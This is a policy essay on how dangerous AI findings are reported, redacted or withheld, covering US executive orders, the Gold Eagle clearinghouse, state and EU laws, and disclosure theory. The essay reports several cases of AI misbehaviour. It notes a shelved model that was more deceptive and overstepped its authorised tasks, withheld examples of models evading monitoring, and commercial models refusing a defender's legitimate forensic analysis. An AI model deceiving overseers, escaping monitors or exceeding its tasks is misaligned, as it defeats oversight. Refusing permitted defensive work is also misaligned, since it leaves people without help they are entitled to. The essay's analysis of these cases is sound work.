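They illustrate the process with an imaginary model that is suddenly much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. Its developer notices this partway through training and tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. The agency repeats the test, finds the result alarming and informs the National Security Council. Meanwhile, the developer tightens security around the model. Federal agencies and the developer then use the model to find flaws in power, water and other systems so that the owners can patch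 them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with little effect.

The launch of Claude Mythos Preview less than two years later tested much of this story, and events went less smoothly. CISA waited about two months after the launch for full access. Epoch AI estimated the model's lead at about seven months, compared with the year in the story. Early warning is also of limited use if nobody has the staff to act on it. In the story, the owners patch the major flaws in time, but open-source maintainers are known to have patched only about an eighth of those that Anthropic had reported by November.

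In a second scenario, someone improves an open-source tool for designing biological molecules until it gives real help with designing pathogens. Nobody can recall a tool that is already public, so the agencies use the reports to follow its progress and gradually develop countermeasures. This goal is more modest and probably more realistic.

O'Brien and colleagues also explain why people who discover dangerous capabilities might not report them. Companies fear that an agency will leak their trade secrets or damage their reputation. A tester whose model works out classified nuclear information could face criminal penalties for receiving it. Confirming a capability can itself be illegal, for example if the only way to prove that a model has designed a working controlled drug is to make the drug. Many employees and hired evaluators had signed non-disclosure agreements, and in 2024 no law protected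 them as whistleblowers.

O'Brien and colleagues mainly proposed that Congress require reports from developers and legally protect the people who make them. At the time, an executive order from President Biden required developers to send some test results to the Commerce Department, but O'Brien and colleagues doubted that the order's legal basis could support a permanent reporting system. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has not replaced it.

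Many of the experts also complained that nobody had defined a dual-use capability precisely enough. With a vague definition, a cautious company may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while another may report nothing because it isn't sure the legal protection would apply.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), signed on 2 June 2026, set up part of such a system. It created a special category of AI model and a clearinghouse for software flaws, but neither requires developers to report anything.

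The category is the "covered frontier model". The order gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified test of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" and choose the score at which a model qualifies. The director of the NSA decides whether a particular model does, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. The order also told officials to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can:

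- ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies
- give the government access to a qualifying model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The early access would come before even a restricted release. If the order had existed in early 2026 and Anthropic had offered the full 30 days, the government would have had Mythos Preview a month before the first Glasswing partners. But 30 days is a maximum, so a developer could offer two days or none. The order also does not specify which agencies can use the model, so the NSA could have it while CISA waits again.

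Publishing the test would show foreign developers which abilities the American government fears most, and a company could train its model to score just below the threshold. But because the test is secret, outsiders can't tell whether the NSA applies the same standard to every company. That was a central complaint after the government forced Fable 5 offline. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but provides no appeal.

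The test covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify on that ground. For biological findings, developers still have to rely on voluntary arrangements, such as the access Anthropic promised the government after the shutdown.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for releasing a model. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed its licence requirement on Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The department used export law, so it did not formally contradict the order. Still, a developer could reasonably doubt how voluntary the framework was.

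### How Gold Eagle works

The clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, handles software flaws. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm K&L Gates, notes that the framework for frontier models is separate. A researcher who discovers that a model can plan a chemical attack therefore has no reason to report this to Gold Eagle.

The White House (2026) announced Gold Eagle on 14 July. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* reports that the Treasury manages it, with contributions from CISA, the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not specified which agency would run it day to day.

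Anyone can report a flaw through VINCE, an online system run by CERT/CC's parent institute at Carnegie Mellon University. Software, including AI tools, analyses and ranks the reports. The most important reports go to CERT/CC, whose analysts may then arrange coordinated disclosure with the maker of the flawed software. Engineers from industry and government help decide which flaws to fix first and help write the fixes.

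Gold Eagle also tries to keep participants from duplicating work. If two banks and a federal agency all plan to run an expensive AI search on the same encryption library, it can suggest that two of them examine something else. An official told reporters that the searches would use models such as Mythos, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

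The last step is to tell the organisations that use the faulty software. At the launch, officials were still building a way to do this without leaking the flaws. Gold Eagle can't order a company to write a patch or a hospital to install one.

It focuses on open-source software. When the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive covered the launch, Anthropic had promised to take part, but the other participating companies had not been named.

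### What experts doubt

A month after the launch, security specialists told Cybersecurity Dive that Gold Eagle might help with some things but was poorly equipped for others, and they were most sceptical about its attempt to coordinate searches. Moussouris pointed out that it can direct only its own participants, while researchers around the world will keep searching whatever they like. She thought a more realistic goal was to stop government agencies from duplicating one another's searches.

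The specialists disagreed about how much it would help to check reports before maintainers see them. Moussouris thinks this could be valuable because it would remove false alarms and duplicates. Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, said the concern about false alarms was "probably a bit outdated", since organisations had learned to use models like Mythos more accurately. According to Anthropic, outside firms confirmed about 94% of the serious-looking findings they checked. This partly supports Lorenc, but a maintainer with hundreds of accurate reports still has to decide which to handle first.

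Telling people which patches matter had more support. The government knows things about foreign hackers' targets that a volunteer programmer doesn't, and can advise the owner of an old industrial system on how to reduce the danger when no patch will work. In Luta Security's *Gold Eagle*, Moussouris cautions that a hospital, a bank and a federal agency run different systems, so no single order of priority will suit all three.

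CERT/CC may not have enough analysts. Suppose Gold Eagle received 5,000 reports over seven months, about as many as Anthropic had sent to open-source projects by November. If each took an analyst three hours, the total would be 15,000 hours, or about 13 analysts working full-time. Moussouris said CERT/CC lacked the money for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months, and attackers may find the same flaws in the meantime.

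Others questioned whether the country needed another clearinghouse. The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat had all recently started projects to fix flaws or coordinate that work. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, wanted the government to rebuild CISA, which had lost staff and partnerships, instead of giving part of its role to the Treasury. Large banks were among the first users of Mythos, which helps explain the Treasury's involvement, but the Treasury has no long relationship with the people who find and fix flaws. Stamos and Lorenc work for companies in this business, and Lorenc's company runs one of the overlapping projects, so neither is neutral on whether the government should compete.

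A central collection of unpatched flaws is also a tempting target. Moussouris asked why anyone would hack more than a thousand projects and companies "if you can hit the bug jackpot all in one place". O'Brien and colleagues foresaw this danger in 2024 and wanted their coordinator to hold as little detail as possible. Gold Eagle can't easily follow that advice, because engineers need the details of a flaw to check and repair it. It could still delete those details once the maker issues a patch, and store the details of unpatched flaws in separate systems so a thief couldn't take everything at once.

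Nobody can tell whether Gold Eagle works without measuring its results. Moussouris recommends recording how many flaws get fixed, how long the fixes take and how often the flaws return, starting before the programme changes anything. She also argues that governments should pay open-source maintainers and consider making commercial software companies liable for flaws. Both measures address the shortage of people to write patches, which a better system for receiving reports would not fix.

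### Whether the NSA may use what it receives

The order requires the Treasury to consult the NSA's director in setting up the clearinghouse. The NSA also breaks into foreign computers, often through unpatched flaws. Healey and Daniel describe the US government as one of the earliest and most prolific users of such methods. A researcher who reports a flaw to Gold Eagle to get it fixed could therefore be giving the NSA a new way into its targets.

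The order doesn't forbid agencies from copying a report or using a flaw before the maker has patched it. The equities process favours disclosure but allows agencies to keep some flaws secret.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives more protection. It shields companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and it limits what agencies may do with that information. Agencies may use it to protect computer systems and for a short list of other purposes, such as preventing a specific threat of death or serious economic harm. Spying on a foreign trade ministry would not obviously fit any of these. But an agency could argue that hacking a terrorist's phone does, and outsiders would struggle to find out that it had made that argument.

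This limit covers only information shared under the Act. If the NSA gets 30 days of early access to a new model and uses it to find flaws, those flaws are the NSA's own discoveries, and only the equities process applies to them. Thirty days is long enough to find many flaws, since Mythos Preview found thousands in a few weeks.

The Act may also expire. Congress has extended it for short periods, most recently until 11 December 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want it extended to 2035, as DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. An official told The Record in July that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" without the law. If the law lapsed, companies would lose their protection from lawsuits, and the limits on agencies would not cover anything shared afterwards.

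The government says Gold Eagle exists to get flaws fixed. In the White House's launch statement, Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, promised to "relentlessly patch vulnerabilities". The design partly supports this, because the reports go through CERT/CC, whose job is to tell software makers about flaws, and an agency can't keep a flaw from a maker that already knows about it. But none of the four senior officials quoted in the statement says whether the NSA may use a flaw before the patch is ready.

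An agency could gain a great deal from the time between a report and a patch without hiding anything. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw in a mail server on 1 September, the NSA sees the report two days later, and the maintainers issue a patch in mid-November. The agency would have ten weeks to read a foreign government's email. An equities review would not necessarily help, because its purpose is to decide whether to tell the maker, and the maker already knows.

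A short written rule could forbid agencies to use any flaw reported through Gold Eagle until a patch was public, and an inspector could check compliance using a log of who had opened each report. The NSA would lose some chances to exploit flaws, though most would be brief if makers patched promptly. The rule might also bring Gold Eagle more reports. Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, told GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that persuading companies to take part could be one of its biggest challenges. Foreign companies have particular reason to hesitate, since Americans have criticised China for a rule that gives its government early notice of flaws. Gold Eagle is voluntary, unlike China's rule, but that may not fully reassure a company in Germany, for example.

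### What the law requires developers to report

California, New York and the European Union have gone further than the executive order by making some reports compulsory. California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. The voluntary Code of Practice explains one way to comply, but companies that don't sign it must still report serious incidents without undue delay.

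The table also includes the agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, which isn't a law.

| Rule | What developers report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if lives are in imminent danger |
| SB 53, large developers | Summaries of catastrophic risks from using their own models internally | The same office | Normally every three months |
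| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| EU Code of Practice | A report on each high-risk model and its safeguards | The AI Office | Normally by the time of release |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Jailbreaks, threats and capabilities of concern | Other members | No public deadline |

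Most of these deadlines start with an incident, and discovering a dangerous capability usually isn't one. Suppose a developer finds in May that its unreleased model can break into hospital networks, but nobody has used it to do so. California would not require an incident report. The developer might mention the capability in a quarterly summary if it thought its own use of the model could cause a catastrophe, and it would have to publish an assessment when it released the model. The EU would normally get a report at release. If the developer kept the model for its own staff until the following spring, hospitals could wait almost a year for a warning. Under the 2024 proposal, CISA would learn about the capability in May.

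Whether a developer must report a theft of model weights depends on how the rules define an incident. A developer that signed the EU Code has five days to report a serious security breach involving a model, including the theft of its weights. California counts a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. If a foreign intelligence service quietly copied a model, the theft would probably not injure anyone at first, so the developer would not have to tell the state, even while the service was using the copy.

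California's law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and some duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These limits spare universities and small companies a lot of paperwork. But training methods keep improving, so a company could build a dangerous model with less computing than the threshold.

California's law lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. New York's law largely follows California's. Developers that sign the EU Code must give the AI Office unredacted model reports, unless a national security law requires redactions, but may publish a shorter version.

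The European approach is better for oversight, because it lets a regulator see information that the public can't. Its exception could matter more as the American system develops. If the NSA's classified test showed that a model had unusual hacking abilities, the developer might be forbidden to tell the AI Office, even though Europeans would be using the same model.

The Forum's agreement is the only arrangement in the table that explicitly covers capabilities before they cause harm. In 2024 O'Brien and colleagues found that developers shared few test results with each other, because they feared losing intellectual property and weren't sure that competition law allowed it. The March 2025 agreement gave members an accepted way to share them. But it does not require members to tell a government, and it does not include developers outside the Forum.

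### What redaction hides

Regulators and the public often have to judge a company's safety from a document that the company has edited. In October 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing their own aims. METR had read material that Anthropic left out of the public version of its risk report. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. But the withheld examples led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

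Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much. This doesn't show that Anthropic meant to mislead anyone. An attacker, or a future model trained on the text, could learn how to escape notice from an example of a model doing so. Even when a company has a sound reason for each deletion, its report can still be too favourable, because the most sensitive examples tend to be the failures.

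California's law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. It is unclear whether a true report that gives the wrong impression through its omissions would break this rule. Describing the kind of material removed would not necessarily correct that impression, because a note such as "Examples of monitoring, withheld for security reasons" could refer to successes or failures.

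METR's solution was to say which way the missing evidence pointed without describing it. Any company could accept this arrangement at little risk to security, as long as the reviewer sees the full report and the company can't delete an unwelcome conclusion. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", so Anthropic evidently did not stop it from publishing harsh criticism.

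Redaction rules have no effect when a company doesn't have to publish a report. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved the model after internal tests. The public learned why from the press on 28 September, when Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal story. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

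SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to announce any of this. The law's public reports are due when a developer releases a model. Developers must report that a model deceived them only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If OpenAI used the model internally, its quarterly summary to California might have covered the problem, but those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law. The EU Code's model report is also due at release.

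OpenAI tested a model and held it back when it failed, as safety advocates usually ask developers to do. Requiring developers to publish every failure could penalize the companies that test most carefully, and might lead others to test less thoroughly. But other developers may be training models in similar ways, and they could check for the same fault if they knew about it. A confidential notice to the government and the Frontier Model Forum, describing in general terms what went wrong, would let those developers check without publicizing each failed test.

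## How the cases compare

Most reporting rules apply to incidents or to whole models, but whether a finder should tell anyone depends more on the kind of finding.

| Finding | Who else could find it | How it could leak | Whether a fix exists, and how fast | Who gains from secrecy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Anyone with access to the model and time to experiment | A copied prompt, a talkative tester or a stolen report | Partly; Anthropic had a new filter for Fable 5 within 18 days, but reworded versions may survive | People at risk from models that nobody has fixed yet; the developer's reputation; attackers who already know the trick |
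| Elicited capability | Other developers, probably within months | A test report, an employee, or the news that the ability exists | No patch for the ability itself; the main DNA-screening platforms had a partial defence in about two weeks, but a vaccine takes far longer | Defenders who use the head start; the developer, which keeps a commercial lead |
| Software flaws | Anyone who searches the same code, increasingly with AI | Theft of a list, use against an alert target, or study of the patch | Usually; some makers need days and some volunteers many months, and users must then install the patch | Users, until a patch is ready; spy agencies, until someone else finds the flaw |
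| Model weights | Nobody can find the same file, but rivals can build an equally capable model | An insider, a trusted partner or an intruder | No; the owner cannot recall a stolen copy | The developer; the public, while defenders catch up; any state with exclusive use |

Nobody can patch an elicited capability or a stolen weights file, so a warning about either is useful only if its recipients can prepare in some other way.

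### When disclosure helps defenders

In 2004 the legal scholar Peter Swire tried to explain why programmers and soldiers give opposite advice about secrecy. Programmers say there is "no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan warned that "loose lips sink ships". Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* summarises his answer. Disclosure can help attackers a little or a lot, and can separately help defenders a little or a lot, which gives four situations. The examples below apply these situations to AI.

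| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: a hacking method that common tutorials already teach | Open source: a flaw that most users have already patched |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: the weights of a leading model | Information sharing: a new jailbreak or an unpatched flaw |

Coordinated disclosure suits the information-sharing cell because defenders learn of the finding first. A finding can change cells over time. A flaw that is unpatched in June belongs under information sharing, but it may move to open source by December if users have installed the patch.

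Swire thought secrecy works best against an attacker who has only one chance. A hidden minefield can surprise an army once, but a hacker can attack a firewall thousands of times with little effort and learn from each failure. In an exchange in *Security & Obscurity* (Aitel 2004), Dave Aitel, who ran a security company, argued that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't always possible when the program runs on somebody else's system. A hosted AI model runs on the developer's system, so the developer can watch an attacker's attempts and close the account. Keeping a safeguard's design secret therefore protects a hosted model for longer than a downloadable one.

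The model is hard to apply because the holder of a secret rarely knows what attackers know. Adam Shostack, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, praised Swire's paper but thought it underestimated how hard it is to judge what an attacker learns from each attempt. Aitel objected that digital theft differs from physical theft because the owner may not notice it: "Do you know if I stole your chair today?" For example, the CIA took 11 months to notice that its hacking tools had been stolen. During that time, the agency would have put them in the military cell, although people outside it already had them.

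Swire later separated the security reasons for secrecy from the competitive ones. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* gives trade secrets as an example of the competitive ones. An AI developer usually has both kinds of reason. Withholding a model may protect the public, but it also hides the developer's methods from rivals, so the developer's opinion that secrecy is safer is weak evidence.

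### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, create a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard even without the details. For example, learning that a nuclear bomb is possible makes it more likely that somebody will build one. Drawing attention to a dangerous option that is already public creates an attention hazard, because it saves an adversary from having to compare many options.

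Redaction mainly reduces the data hazard. The researchers who withheld the structures of 40,000 toxic molecules still spread the idea. Redaction also hinders science. *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), a study of AI systems that attack and repair software, leaves out the private targets, exploit instructions and patches, and acknowledges that this limits other researchers' ability to rerun the tests.

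Secrecy can create hazards of its own. Bostrom warns that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who notices it may conclude that the hidden idea is valuable. The order that took Fable 5 offline, for example, gave foreign intelligence services a public reason to think the model was worth stealing. Holding secrets can also make someone a target, which Bostrom calls a "knowing-too-much hazard". Clearinghouses that collect unpatched flaws run this risk.

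Bostrom also suggests that military secrets may leak faster as the leader gets further ahead, so a country may be unable to hide more than about one generation of technology. If this holds for AI, a developer that doubles its lead will keep it for less than twice as long.

The concept's main limitation is that it covers only harm. Bostrom does not weigh the harms of information against its benefits, though he says a policy would have to. The report that lets Microsoft repair Windows is also an information hazard, since a thief could use it. Calling a finding hazardous is therefore a reason to handle it carefully, but doesn't determine who should receive it.

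### How one holder can decide for all

A secret that several people hold lasts only while all of them keep it. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) argues that this leads to too much disclosure even when every holder wants what is best for everyone. Each holder estimates the value of publishing with some error, and if publishing is harmful, the holder who most underestimates the harm is the one who publishes.

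If each of N holders independently has a probability p of wrongly concluding that publication is beneficial, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose their errors in estimating the harm follow a bell curve centered on zero, and the true harm equals one standard deviation of those errors. Each holder then has about a 16% chance of making the mistake. The chance that at least one publishes is about 50% with four holders and 82% with ten.

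Holders can correct for this by pooling their evidence, voting, or requiring a larger expected benefit before they act alone. In one version of the model, two holders should each publish only if they estimate the benefit at more than 0.54 standard deviations, and four only if they estimate it at more than one standard deviation. Letting one member decide for the group would also work fairly well, even if that member were chosen by an arbitrary rule such as height, because only one person's judgement could then lead to a mistaken release. Discussion is harder when the information is dangerous, since asking ten colleagues whether to publish a jailbreak may mean showing it to them.

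The same problem occurs in reverse when any one party can block an action. If four AI companies must all approve publishing a jailbreak, and each has a 16% chance of wrongly refusing, they will block a beneficial publication about half the time. The curse is therefore an argument against giving every developer a veto, as well as against letting every researcher decide alone whether to publish.

Bostrom and colleagues accept that people who defied their peers have often done good. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War, probably against the judgement of most colleagues with access. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, argues that society already discourages dissent enough, and that anyone who wants to stop an action should point to specific harms. But it accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution.

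Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks institutions often control the curse without anyone calculating its effect. For example, a chemist can safely propose a doubtful drug because later trials are meant to catch its side effects. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. A model that can help design a pathogen fits all three descriptions. An ordinary software flaw fits them much less well, since the industry has decades of experience with disclosure deadlines and embargoes.

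### Why AI may differ from software

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) warned AI researchers against copying computer security's disclosure practices. It responded to the debate over GPT-2, in which supporters of openness had pointed out that software flaws often stay secret for only about a month.

"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" argues that publication helps attackers who can use the knowledge but would not otherwise have obtained it. The paper calls this the "Goldilocks zone", because an amateur may not understand the research and a leading laboratory may not need it. Publication helps defenders if they didn't already have the knowledge, a solution exists, and they can spread the solution at a reasonable cost. Software often meets these conditions, because makers can write many patches within weeks and distribute them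 automatically.

Disclosure tends to help defenders less in other fields than in software. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one of its ordinary keys. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system, building by building. Publishing the design of a uranium centrifuge would help a country make a bomb without helping its neighbour build a better shelter. Shevlane and Dafoe thought AI misuse was often similarly hard to remedy because it exploits social habits. Criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice over the telephone, for example, exploited people's trust in familiar voices, which no patch can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing would reduce security in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in software.

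Researchers who had published text generators replied that attackers could build their own and that defenders needed examples to train detectors. But one of those teams, which built the fake-news generator Grover, found that once its detector had removed the articles it could recognise, the rest were harder to detect unless the team trained the detector on many of them.

A better reply today is that many dangerous AI findings concern software. Maintainers can patch the flaws that Mythos Preview found, so these flaws belong on the software side of Shevlane and Dafoe's comparison. However, only about one in eight of Anthropic's reports has a known patch, so the assumption that repairs are quick is weaker than it was in 2020. Shevlane and Dafoe's warning applies more clearly to biology. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study suggesting that attackers already have the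 advantage there and that AI may increase it.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, develops the point that some attackers would get the capability anyway. In Commey's analysis, withholding a capability delays only people who can't get it another way. With illustrative rates, 39% of well-equipped adversaries and 50% of ordinary defenders would still lack an equivalent model after a year. Releasing the model would then help a larger share of defenders than of these adversaries, if both groups could make equal use of it. But it would also help nearly all casual criminals, who would otherwise still lack an equivalent. Whether withholding is worthwhile therefore depends heavily on how much harm casual criminals could do.

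Restrictions have already hindered one defender. In July 2026, Hugging Face was investigating a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. According to Commey, commercial models refused to analyse the attacker's commands because their safeguards treated them as an attack. Hugging Face finished the analysis on its own computers with GLM 5.2, a model with downloadable weights.

### How long a secret stays exclusive

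Suppose a secret has a yearly chance r of rediscovery and a yearly chance l of leaking, and the two are independent. The chance that it is still exclusive after T years is:

((1 − r)(1 − l))^T

If r is 5.7% and nothing leaks, this gives 0.943^5, or about 75%, after five years. The table also includes higher rates and an assumed 5% yearly chance of a leak.

| Yearly rediscovery rate | Exclusive after one year, no leaks | Exclusive after five years, no leaks | Exclusive after five years, 5% yearly chance of a leak |
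|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7%, the published rate for Busby's exploits | 94% | 75% | 58% |
| 13%, roughly the rate their average life implies | 87% | 50% | 39% |
| 20%, a higher assumption | 80% | 33% | 25% |
| 40%, an assumption for heavy use of AI | 60% | 8% | 6% |

If others have a 5.7% chance of finding a flaw each year, an agency that keeps it secret will probably still be the only one that knows about it after five years. If the chance is 20%, someone else will probably have found it by then and may be using it to attack the people the agency is supposed to protect.

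The formula assumes constant rates, but a new AI model can raise the chance of rediscovery on the day of its release. The formula also doesn't account for how the holder uses the secret. CERT/CC points out that somebody may observe an exploit in use. An agency that uses an exploit every week should therefore assume a higher value of l than an agency that keeps one in reserve.

Capabilities may lose their exclusivity much faster than flaws do. If rivals had a 50% chance of matching a capability in each half-year, a half-life of six months, only 25% of such capabilities would remain exclusive after one year and about 6% after two. This half-life is an assumption, but it is consistent with results from AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, which found that leading models with downloadable weights matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on a set of short hacking tasks. In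 its 2025 tests the gap was six to ten months. But Commey cautions that the gap between release dates isn't the time a particular attacker needs to get a model and use it. The half-life could be shorter for a state that steals weights and longer for a gang without enough chips.

### Why a stockpile is riskier than its average

An agency with 100 exploits and a 5.7% rediscovery rate would lose about six in the first year. It could replace them, and each loss would usually lead to a patch. If the agency instead faced a 5% yearly chance of having all 100 stolen, its average loss would be similar, at five exploits a year, but it would lose the whole stockpile at once, about once every 20 years on average.

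A 5% yearly chance of theft means a 40% chance of at least one theft over ten years. A thief who succeeds in the tenth year gets everything the agency has collected since the first. Software makers would then have to patch all the flaws at once, and they could start only after somebody noticed the theft.

If the agency divides its exploits equally among five stores, each with an independent 5% chance of theft per year, it is very unlikely to lose all of them in the same year. However, the chance of losing at least one store rises to about 23%, and an insider with access to every store could still steal them all. Holding fewer exploits reduces the loss in either case.

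Rediscovery may also start to come in batches. If a new model can find 30 of the agency's 100 flaws, everyone who runs it on the same programs could find many of those 30 within weeks. The yearly average would then be a poor predictor of rediscoveries in a particular month.

### The cost of telling too soon

Publishing a flaw before a fix exists gives it to every attacker, while keeping it secret until a fix is ready exposes users only to people who find or steal it in the meantime. If the rediscovery rate is 13% a year and the fix takes 60 days, the chance that somebody else finds the flaw before it is fixed is about 2%. For most flaws, waiting is therefore safer than immediate publication, unless attackers are already using the flaw or users can protect themselves without a patch.

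The time to fix matters as much as the rate of rediscovery, and a slow fix can leave people in more danger than a high rate does. With an annual rate of 40% and a 60-day fix, the chance of rediscovery before the fix is about 8%. With an annual rate of only 13% and a fix that takes a year, the chance is 13%.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) lists three conditions for coordinated disclosure to work: attackers don't yet know about the flaw, the maker can patch it before they find it, and users can install the patch before attackers use it to work out an exploit. AI makes all three less likely. The paper uses a figure of about 63 days for the average time software companies take to fix a known flaw.

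Landolt and colleagues model a laboratory's choice of when to release a new AI model that helps with both attack and defence. Giving it to both sides at once leads to more attacks, because an attacker needs only a working exploit, while a defender must also test a patch and wait for users to install it. Releasing it early to defenders lowers the modelled frequency of attacks from 0.34 to about 0.26 per round. For a model like Mythos Preview, the best head start for defenders is 168 days. That figure deserves little confidence, since the estimates of what each AI model can do came from GPT-5.1 playing five imaginary experts. They also assume that attackers stay one generation behind until the public release.

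Commey drops that last assumption. If defenders finish their repairs at a yearly rate μ, rivals match the capability at a rate λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance that a defender finishes before both the public release and the first rival is:

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The assumed six-month half-life makes λ about 1.39. A company that needs 63 days on average to write patches has about a 57% chance of finishing within a nine-week head start, which is how long Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview after announcing it. A volunteer project that needs a year has a 14% chance. Extending the head start to six months raises these chances to 78% and 29%. Even an unlimited head start would give the volunteers only a 42% chance, because a rival would probably match the model first. Helping them write patches faster would raise their chance more than withholding the model for longer.

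### The equities questions applied to AI

The charter of the American equities process lists questions for officials to consider before they keep a software flaw secret. The table applies the main questions to three AI findings and marks where the questions fail.

| Question | Jailbreak | Biological capability | Weights file |
|---|---|---|---|
| How widely do people use the product? | Applies, but officials must count every model the jailbreak works on | **Fails**: a pathogen can harm people who have never used the model | **Fails**: the number of copies matters more than the number of users |
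| How likely are others to find it? | Applies, including to close variants | Applies: when will another model have the same ability? | **Partly fails**: others can steal the file or build an equal, but cannot discover it |
| What harm could an attacker do? | Applies, but the answer depends on the model behind the safeguards | Applies, though a full test could be dangerous or illegal | **Partly fails**: the file includes abilities that nobody has tested |
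| Can the maker patch it, and will users install the patch? | **Partly fails**: users of a hosted model install nothing, and the fix may be incomplete | **Fails**: any defence has to come from DNA suppliers, laboratories and health services | **Fails**: no patch affects a stolen copy |
| What is it worth to spies or soldiers, and is there an alternative? | Applies, but an agency could ask the developer for a model with fewer safeguards | **Fails** for offensive use, because a treaty bans biological weapons | Applies: would a hosted model do the same work? |
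| How would companies and other countries react? | Applies | Applies, and secrecy could look like a weapons programme | Applies, especially to allies who depend on the same developer |

A jailbreak fits the questions best, but the charter might not cover it. The Shostack + Friends Blog quotes the exclusions, including misuse of a device's available features and the discovery that a system has no security features by design. An official could argue that a jailbreak only misuses an available feature, the chat box. A biological capability is even further outside the charter's scope, because the model may be working as its developer intended.

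The questions also depend on the assumption that the software's maker is the person to tell. A board reviewing a biological capability would need to ask who could prepare for it without learning how to reproduce it. A DNA supplier might need a list of sequences to block, while a hospital might need only advice on which treatments to stock. For a weights file, the board would need to ask who can run it and how quickly anyone would notice if it were stolen.
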